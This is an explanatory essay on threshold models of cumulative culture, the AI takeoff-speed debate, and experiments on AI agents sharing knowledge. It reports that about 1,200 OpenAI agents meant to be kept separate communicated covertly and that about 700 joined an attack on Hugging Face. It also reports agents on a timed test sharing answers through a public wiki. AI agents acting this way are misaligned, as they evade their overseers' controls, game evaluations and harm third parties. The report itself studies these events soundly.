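Early hominins might have retained combinations of traditions even if individuals could not copy know-how. This is the social protocell hypothesis, named after the simple compartments that may have preceded living cells. A chimpanzee-like community grows until conflict splits it roughly in half. Each half inherits most of the parent community's combination of traditions, although individuals still reinvent each technique for themselves. An early combination might have included finding carcasses, defending them and breaking the bones with rocks.

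When a group splits in two, both halves reliably keep a combination of traditions only if enough people know each one. If five people know a tradition and each joins either half at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five join the same half. For a combination of five such traditions, the chance that both halves keep all five is about 72%. If ten people know each tradition, the chance is 99%.

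Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, simulated communities competing for land. Communities with more complex combinations of traditions obtained more food from large carcasses, so they grew, expanded and split more often. Complexity levelled off at about five linked traditions. Splits caused almost no losses in communities with four linked traditions, but reduced successful reproduction by about 5% in those with five and 20% in those with six. When communities could also develop practices that made social learning more effective, complexity kept rising throughout the 20,000 simulated years.

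The simulation shows that culture could accumulate in this way, but not that it did. It assumes that more complex combinations keep yielding more food and that traditions never spread between communities. Andersson and Czárán acknowledge that fidelity remains essential, but here it means how reliably a community passes on its combination of traditions. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, a 2025 overview, argues against a related proposal that people can depend on one another more and more without their society becoming a unit that reproduces in the Darwinian sense.

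Under the hypothesis, cumulative culture could have begun more than 2.5 million years ago, while faithful copying of know-how appeared only about half a million years ago. The earlier date is hard to test with the stone-tool record, because the hypothesis predicts that tools stayed simple while their uses became more complex, and counting the steps in toolmaking would not detect that change.

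## Do threshold models explain why humans gained so much power over other apes?

Threshold models can explain how a small difference between species came to matter so much, but they leave open whether this is what happened. The argument from a threshold to human power has four steps:

1. The cognitive difference between early humans and other apes was small.
2. It moved fidelity, or some other parameter, past a threshold.
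3. Knowledge then accumulated.
4. The accumulated knowledge gave humans power over other species and their surroundings.

The models mainly support the middle step of this argument, that a small difference in transmission fidelity can produce a large difference in accumulated knowledge. They don't test whether the difference in fidelity was small, because the modeller chooses its size. Modellers also mostly assume that knowledge brings power.

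### How small was the difference?

The best-known evidence for a small difference comes from *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave children and apes a battery of tests. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, two-and-a-half-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did much better on social problems.

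The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years left to grow. Testing human adults would probably show a larger gap, but adults have also absorbed decades of culture. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that even children outperform chimpanzees in some studies of physical reasoning, and more readily abandon a learned solution for a better one.

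Researchers also disagree about what the difference was. One candidate is memory for the order of events. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) discusses it as a possible bottleneck for language, cooking and complex culture. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* disputes this, reporting that both humans and chimpanzees tell sequences apart more easily when the order makes causal sense.

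An accurate memory for order would be a good example of an ability that selection might not favor. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* finds that it is unlikely to evolve because it makes learning slow. With ten possible events there are 100,000 sequences of five, and an animal that treated every sequence as different would have to learn about each separately.

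Comparing living species can't settle the question. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes have been evolving in a world shaped by culture for roughly ten thousand generations. A trait that now sets humans apart may therefore be a result of cumulative culture and not its cause. If so, the original difference, which nobody can measure, may have been smaller than today's.

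### From a threshold to power

In these models, a small change can decide whether a trait survives if fidelity times the number of demonstrators is already close to 1. The models don't show that human ancestors were close to this threshold, or that fidelity was what changed.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that early humans first began to live with unrelated people, divide their work and move often between camps, and that accurate copying and teaching evolved within that way of life. In the simplest threshold model, this means that the number of demonstrators rose before fidelity did.

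Individual ability could also have been the parameter that mattered. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which social learning takes root only when individuals are moderately capable relative to their environment. Less capable individuals behave too unreliably to be worth learning from, and more capable ones have little need to learn from others.

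Fidelity may also have risen more than once. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list genetic changes that may have improved it, such as those that enabled joint attention and language, followed by cultural changes, such as breaking a task into easier steps. Compulsory schooling, another such cultural change, came only after the Industrial Revolution.

Crossing a threshold for survival doesn't guarantee accumulation either. Andersson and Czárán describe animal culture as a dead end because its traditions can persist for generations without generally becoming better or more complex. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, culture accumulates only if a population keeps gaining traits faster than it loses them.

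The link from knowledge to power is mostly an assumption in these models. Lewis and Laland give each trait a number for usefulness, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* assumes that knowledge reduces the risk of death. Neither model includes a competing species.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains why culture may not even make a population better adapted. Suppose that knowing where to hunt this year adds 10 units of fitness, and finding out alone takes away 3. Individuals who find out for themselves gain 7. The first copiers gain the full 10, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more copiers learn from other copiers, and their information is more often out of date. Once that information is right only 70% of the time, copiers also average 7, so copying stops spreading and the population is no better off than before anyone copied.

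Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard, they can improve on what they inherit, and they can choose successful people to learn from. All three appear somewhere in the models, but a population that became better only at copying would not necessarily gain any of them.

Pinker's *The cognitive niche* gives a reason to expect knowledge to bring power. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison and speed, and their predators normally take many generations to evolve a response. People can devise a trap or a way to remove the poison within a lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. The advantage grows if people also pass on their methods.

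### Why power would come late

When a population crosses the threshold for accumulation, only the growth rate of its knowledge changes at first, so power should arrive after a delay.

The earlier example of a growing repertoire gives an idea of how long. Each existing trait leads to a new one every 50 generations on average, and a generation lasts 25 years. The table shows how long the repertoire takes to become a hundred times larger:

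| Average life of a trait | Change per generation | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 45 generations | −0.2% | Never; it shrinks |
| 55 generations | +0.2% | 63,000 years |
| 100 generations | +1.0% | 11,500 years |
| 200 generations | +1.5% | 7,700 years |
| Traits never disappear | +2.0% | 5,800 years |

Human history includes long delays. Sterelny (2011), in *From hominins to humans*, discusses the gap between the first anatomically modern humans and the appearance of modern behaviour. According to Boyd and colleagues, people reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and had settled almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, add that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by organisms with no cultural learning.

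A delay is weak evidence for a threshold, though, because any exponential growth looks slow at first. The record also rules out the simplest version, in which humans crossed a single threshold 600,000 years ago and their repertoire then doubled every 9,500 years. It would have doubled 63 times by now, and every original trait would have about nine billion billion descendants. Either the crossing came much later, something held growth back for most of that time, or the growth rate rose in several stages.

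### Individual intelligence or shared knowledge?

On one reading of this history, small improvements in individual intelligence greatly increase what a species can do, so reasoning somewhat better than other apes about causes was enough to transform human abilities. On the other reading, most of the gain came from shared knowledge, and a human cut off from it would not be far ahead of other apes.

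Pinker, who defends the importance of reasoning, cites an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had filled a burrow with smoke and dug several holes without finding the animal. One then knotted the end of a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others listened at the surface, marked where the sound came from and dug straight down to the armadillo. Pinker notes that the hunters combined inherited knowledge with improvisation, so the story also shows how closely the two work together.

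Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they doubt that this is enough to explain humans' success. Their best-known example is John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The crew had a large library and three years' food, but they all died in a place where the Netsilik had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903–1904 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs.

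Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller, but the crew may have had lead poisoning and didn't know how to live off the land there. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better test because they were living in their own territory. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. They remembered these things existed but could not recreate them for about forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island showed them how.

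People also follow useful practices they don't understand. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The cyanide can do serious harm over time in amounts too small to taste, so someone who trusted their own judgement might skip part of the long preparation.

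All this shows that intelligence is not enough for human success, but it doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant, since no chimpanzee could have learned in two winters what Amundsen did. Children's unaided inventions are suggestive but equally limited evidence. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* tested children on tasks based on what wild apes do, so it can't show how much further an isolated adult would get.

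Threshold models fit both readings, because better reasoning alone can take a population across the threshold. In the table, each trait leads to a new one about every 50 generations, so a repertoire shrinks if traits last only 45. If people became clever enough to invent 20% more often, each trait would lead to a new one about every 42 generations, and the repertoire would start to grow. A modest gain in individual intelligence would then have a very large effect, but only because people share what they discover.

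Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, found a similar dependence in a simulation. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who seldom innovated and mostly recombined what others already knew. Social and individual learning abilities may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo animals living in similar conditions and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. This would be expected if selection for social learning also improves individual learning, although comparing two species can't rule out other causes.

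### The chimpanzee argument about AI

People also use this history as evidence in a debate about how suddenly AI will advance. Humans became far more capable than other apes within a few million years, which is fast by evolutionary standards. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain could do that, a small change to an AI system might also make it far more capable.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI progress will probably be more continuous than human evolution was, because of what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on making technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unselected for a long time. Once such skills began to improve reproductive success, selection improved them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their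 systems useful, so they should adopt simple improvements as they become available.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump as soon as it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so sooner.

Boyd and Richerson's fitness valley, which keeps a useful copying ability from spreading while it is rare, supports Christiano's account of evolution. Developers can cross such a valley because they can pay for something that brings no immediate return, but they may not notice that it is worth crossing.

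The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines both halves of the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI systems.

Ngo considers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

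- Such skills are not very useful without human-like general and social abilities (40%).
- They would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex for other animals to acquire (15%).

Christiano's argument fits best with the view that natural selection failed to favour cultural skills in other apes. Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, which supports this view. Natural selection might have failed because language and teaching mainly help others, but other kinds of altruism have evolved despite this obstacle, often starting among relatives.

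Ngo supports the idea that culture becomes useful abruptly by citing Lewis and Laland and noting that raising the chance of a successful copy from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a transmission chain. This is correct, but raising the chance from 80% to 90% also doubles the expected length, so the length increases steeply but smoothly, without a jump.

Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's influential critique, *Perceptrons*. An insight that arrives late can have a larger effect because much more computing power is available by then. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so train for whatever is easy to measure. They could then miss things for much the same reasons as evolution did.

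Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that there is little doubt that simple changes exist, since humans evolved from something like a chimpanzee. Shah thinks what matters is what a process selects for, not how intelligently it searches. Even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they judged systems by their usefulness. Shah gives the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's progress in algebra looks sudden only because the student had been working on something else.

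Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that these monkeys would advance much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Shah agreed they would, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. The fidelity models can't settle this disagreement, because breeding for culture would remove the fitness valley but leave the threshold for accumulation in place.

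Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more abrupt transition, instead emphasizes general intelligence. He argues that chimpanzees are of little use for building a nuclear plant because their intelligence isn't general. Selection gave humans brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to master nuclear physics. A search that produces this kind of generality could therefore produce many abilities at once, whatever it was selecting for. Yudkowsky allows that people also needed later mental techniques, which spread without any change in the brain, so shared knowledge may still explain much of humans' advantage over other apes.

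Yudkowsky also compares the arrival of transformative AI to that of the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly weaker predecessor. The comparison suits a threshold model because a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other. But the time between rounds matters as much as the threshold. If each round produces 1.001 times as much as the last, the total doubles after about 690 rounds. That takes a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb, but about 17,000 years if each round is a human generation.

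Herrmann and colleagues' cultural intelligence hypothesis suggests another reason why the human transition might not repeat itself. It attributes humans' cognitive advantages mainly to special skills for learning from others. Chimpanzees had neither these skills nor a large body of knowledge to use them on, and lacking each made it harder to develop the other. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing from the start, so any improvement in using that knowledge is useful immediately. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise argues that ancestral humans' abilities rose smoothly with brain size, and that AI research has no unused resource comparable to the one that cultural accumulation released. This is a good reason not to expect the same jump again, but it applies less to AI systems that learn from one another's discoveries, because a new feedback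 loop could start there.

### What can one successful species show?

Only one living species has crossed whatever threshold there was. Pinker concedes that this rules out the usual statistical tests of whether a trait and an outcome go together across many species. Stout and Hecht (2017) likewise describe comparative methods as poorly suited to unique events, and propose working out in detail how humans acquire technical skills. Hands free for tool use, meat-eating, group living, language and long childhoods all occur together in the human lineage, so comparing species cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

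A single success is also weak evidence of how hard the threshold is to cross. The first species to cross may take the land and food that another would have needed, so there could be just one even if several were close. And because only a species that has crossed can ask the question, we would observe at least one success however unlikely it was. If 20 lineages each had an independent 1% chance of crossing, and at least one crossed, the probability that only one did would be 91%. With a 5% chance each, it would still be 59%.

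Even if a threshold separates humans from other apes, a further gain in ability wouldn't necessarily have a similar effect. In the table above, extending a trait's life from 45 to 55 generations turns decline into growth. Extending it from 200 generations to forever raises growth only from 1.5% to 2% per generation, because growth can't exceed the rate of invention. Faster invention would still speed up growth. There could also be higher thresholds, but the difference between chimpanzees and humans isn't evidence of them.

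The size of that difference also depends on how long one species' repertoire has been growing while the other's has not. A repertoire that grows 1% per generation becomes more than fifty times larger in 400 generations, or 10,000 years. If a second species' repertoire started at the same size and grew 1.1% per generation, it would be only about one and a half times as large as the first after the same period. The gap would be smaller if the two species could learn from each other.

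## Which threshold parameters do AI systems change?

AI systems change fidelity, innovation and population size together, but by less than the ease of copying them suggests. Developers can duplicate a trained system without error and run thousands of copies at once. However, what one copy learns while working usually reaches the others through notes, shared files or retraining, all of which can lose information. Copies of the same system also tend to make the same mistakes.

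### Exact copies and lossy notes

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Copying the weights has a fidelity of 1, so in the simplest threshold model a trait would last forever, even with a single demonstrator. *Time Without Death* (2026) contrasts this lossless copying with culture, which does not depend on what kind of learner holds it. Exact copying works only between identical systems. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), nobody can read the knowledge in weights directly or move it to a different language model, and it is hard to update without side effects.

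Weights also usually stay fixed while an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) is working. Others benefit from an agent's discovery only if the agent writes it down or a developer retrains them on it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much of what agents learn survives when they write it down. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and two of the lamps show how to set the dials. A single play-through, or life, was too short to work out the rules, but agents usually did well if they started with a 300-character statement of them.

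Liu tested six AI systems. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In another, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six systems learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth life. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agents gained from experience.

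Liu then varied what each agent received. The table gives average scores over the last four lives for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI system, in the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What each new agent starts with | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of all earlier lives | 4.29 |
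| Its own memories (one agent plays all eight lives) | 4.24 |

An agent that reads the full record does as well as one that lived through it, so replacing the agent causes no loss. Most of the loss comes from summarising summaries. A rule that takes several lifetimes to work out exists at first only as scattered observations, and agents leave out observations when they don't yet see why they matter. Asking agents to record evidence or list open questions made little difference.

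When one of Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. This pattern resembles the case of one demonstrator with rediscovery. At those rates, losses balance gains when notes contain 14/(14 + 11), or 56%, of the facts, and Sol's notes levelled off at 50%.

More capable AI systems still have the problem, but in harder games. Sol lost almost nothing in games that a single agent solved within two lives, but about one mark out of five in those it solved after the fourth life or never. Weaker systems lost less in games that they could barely learn even when they remembered every life, because they had little to pass on. The loss is therefore greatest in games that are only just within a system's reach. Complete records avoid this loss, but they grow with every life, and an agent can take in only a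 limited amount of text at once. Mesoudi's model of learning costs has a similar limit.

### Innovation needs a filter

AI systems can innovate. In 2026 they proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures. In Liu's games, single agents running on the two strongest systems scored within about half a mark of agents that knew the rules from the start, while those on the other four systems fell short by 1.6 to 2.7 marks. Modest differences between AI systems can therefore lead to large differences in what they discover.

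A faster supply of ideas helps only if good ideas outlast bad ones. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tested this with four small language models that solved problems in mathematics and science. When one proposed a solution, the others checked it, and it could enter a shared memory only if they all approved. Once 1,024 approved solutions had accumulated, Zhuang retrained the models on them.

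The language models' average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 41.5% to 54.8%. It reached only 49.6% without the shared memory and 45.5% without retraining. Without peer checking, it fell to 37.8%. Retraining can therefore make a population less accurate if it preserves errors along with successes.

Unanimous approval works best when the checkers err independently. If each of three checkers has a 20% chance of approving a wrong answer, all three approve it 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it 20% of the time, as often as a single checker would.

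### Why ten thousand copies are not ten thousand learners

Large groups of AI agents have already worked together without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 during evaluations at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems and data.

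Eichhorn and colleagues then ran an experiment with groups of five copies of the same AI system. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function at eight points of its choice. Some groups had a message board but no instruction to use it. When all five copies had the same functions, they could pool up to 40 tests per function instead of relying on eight.

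Only three of the 13 systems clearly benefited. Google's Argon 4 gained the most. Its average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average earns 0.5. Three of Anthropic's four systems posted nothing.

Copies can therefore help one another by searching in different places, but because they share the same training, they are likely to favor the same ideas and miss the same errors. In Zhuang's experiment, a mixed group improved faster and reached a higher level than more uniform groups.

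In Henrich's model, the best of N learners leads the average by β ln N, where β measures the spread of their results. If copies of an AI system have half the spread of independent learners, the best of 10,000 copies is only as far ahead as the best of 100 independent learners.

The critical population size is even more sensitive. When α/β is 7, it is about 616, and halving β raises it to about 675,000. More accurate learning lowers it, and if α, the typical loss in copying, is also halved, the critical size returns to about 616.

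These values are illustrative and were not measured in AI agents. Developers can also increase variation by combining different AI systems or giving copies different information. The number of copies alone is a poor guide to whether a population of agents is above its critical size.

### Do agents build on what others leave behind?

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents could pass on languages they had invented. Pairs of agents had to treat a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms, the other had the treatment instructions, and every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the agents could discuss their performance between rounds, the stronger AI systems invented terse codes. In one pair, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

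The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions but no explanation of the code. Newcomers learned some codes much better than others. In one case, the original pair succeeded in 94% of further rounds, but the pair with a newcomer succeeded in at most 55%. In another, the pair with a newcomer succeeded in 97%, compared with 85% for the original pair. Llama 3.3, a weaker system that never developed its own code, partly learned codes from a stronger one.

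AI agents can learn something they fail to invent, like the bumblebees with the two-step box. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current language models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the researchers replaced only one agent in each pair, and the new pairs had no discussions between rounds in which to improve the code, so the experiment is better evidence of inheritance than of accumulation.

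De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed a case outside the laboratory. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test found that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to leave questions and answers for others taking the same test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory, so knowledge could reach later agents only through the wiki.

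The agents soon shared a vocabulary and a style of username. They chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to how often they could see each option. De Marzo and his coauthors simulated newcomers who copied 93% of the parts of their names from recent names and invented the rest. The simulation closely matched how common each part became, although its newcomers had no preference for better names.

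This kind of copying helps agents coordinate, but it spreads a bad convention as easily as a good one. An outsider could steer the whole population by writing on a page early. Older discoveries were also easy to miss. When agents added to an existing page for the first time, 89% of their additions went to pages changed in the wiki's last 100 edits. The wiki could therefore hold far more than later agents were likely to use.

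*TerraLingua* (2026) places agents in a simulated world with limited food and lifespans, where they can write texts that remain after they die. Later agents developed these texts into branching lineages, which the researchers consider consistent with cumulative culture. However, the world has no set goal, and the researchers relied on another AI system to interpret what happened, so it is hard to tell whether the texts improved or only became more elaborate.

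### The equal-computation test

A stricter test is whether later agents outperform isolated agents using the same amount of computation. Chains of people often fail the equivalent test, but Derex and colleagues reply that human culture doesn't need to pass it, since no individual lives for many generations. This argument is weaker for AI, because a developer can let one agent keep working, at least until its record becomes too long to use.

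So far, there is little evidence that groups of agents pass the test. Liu's chains played as many lives as the single agents, but did worse than them when passing on notes and only roughly matched them when passing on full records. Eichhorn and colleagues describe a study by Jha and colleagues in which agents could copy one another's skill files. Copying helped one AI system find useful skills sooner, but agents that copied did not clearly outperform independent learners at the same cost. The message-board experiment doesn't equalise resources, because an isolated agent had only eight tests per function and a group could pool 40.

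Zhuang's results are more favourable. Language models in the group scored 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points higher on average than the same models trained with the best isolated method. But peer checking takes extra computation, so these results pass the test only if the isolated models used as much computation.

A group that fails the test can still be worthwhile. Eight agents that work in parallel and pool their records might finish in a fraction of the time one agent needs, even if the total computation is the same.

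### Is there a new threshold for AI agents?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI will not repeat the sudden leap in capability that humans made. In Pope's account, almost everything other animals learn is lost when they die, leaving only slow genetic change to accumulate. Pope estimates that a human brain makes over a billion learning updates in 20 years, so even if each generation passed on only one ten-thousandth of what it learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Humans gained enormously when they began to build on what earlier generations had learned, but AI developers already do the equivalent by training each new system on the written record of human culture.

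Steven Byrnes replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that this argument covers only the generation and transmission of ideas. Progress also needs people to select the better ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes argues that AI systems able to do this across many fields could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

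When Byrnes wrote this, AI systems had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on their own. Their proofs since then show that they can find and select good ideas, at least where a computer can check the answer. Whether they can accumulate those ideas is less certain. Byrnes pointed out that people who notice a mistake can permanently change what they believe, while a language model's correction lasted only for the current task unless developers retrained the model.

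Under the threshold models, Pope and Byrnes could both be partly right. Suppose agents make some discoveries directly from human knowledge, and each discovery leads to an average of R others before agents lose track of it. If R is 0.5, each original discovery eventually leads to one more on average, and if R is 0.9, it leads to nine. If R is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing until agents run short of computing power or solvable problems.

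A threshold therefore remains for knowledge that agents discover themselves, even though they start with human culture. But the benefits would rise steeply before R reached 1, so developers would probably have some warning.

R depends on memory as well as intelligence. If a discovery leads to a new one every two months and agents lose track of it after one month, R is 0.5. If better records keep it in use for three months, R rises to 1.5. Liu's results make such an improvement plausible, since better access to records greatly raised scores without any change to the AI system. But none of these experiments estimates R, so they don't show how close agents are to the threshold.

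### Could AI slow human accumulation?

AI also changes how people learn from one another. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to compare two ways of using AI. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute let it do most of the work.

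Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses make learning more accurate, which lowers α, and make results more alike, which lowers β. In one comparison, complementary use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both. The table applies these cuts to Henrich's equation for 1,000 people, starting with α = 7 and β = 1:

| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls below the demonstrator | Critical population size | Change in mean skill per generation |
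|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 616 | +0.48 |
| Complement | 5.1 | 204 | +1.51 |
| Substitute | 3.2 | 616 | +0.24 |

Substitution gives each learner the best immediate result, but the population then improves half as fast as it would without AI. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations that adopted complementary use took 18 generations to overtake those that adopted substitution. Yet substitution won when the two competed within a single population, because people copied the habits of more skilled people. Complementary use could prevail if people interacted mainly within separate groups, since groups that kept more variation did better. These results depend on how much AI reduces each parameter, and the reductions in the table are assumptions.

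*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a sharper threshold. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can bear. People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, and the general knowledge they gain becomes available to others in their community.

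Accurate personal advice from AI makes effort spent on learning less worthwhile. People make better decisions at first, but they contribute less general knowledge. As that knowledge becomes scarcer, learning becomes less rewarding, and people put in even less effort.

If effort responds strongly enough to rewards, the model has two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI advice widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse. Beyond a certain accuracy, a community loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with. Better sharing of what people learn makes collapse less likely.

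This result applies only if AI cannot fully replace human learning as a source of general knowledge. If AI systems produce some of that knowledge, collapse leaves a community with less of it, but still some.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for help. The decline fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less.

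*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of professional Go players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones that differed from both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players. AI can therefore increase human variation as well as reduce it. But Go players still have to choose their own moves in a match, which gives them a reason to keep learning. People who can delegate their work to AI may lose that reason.
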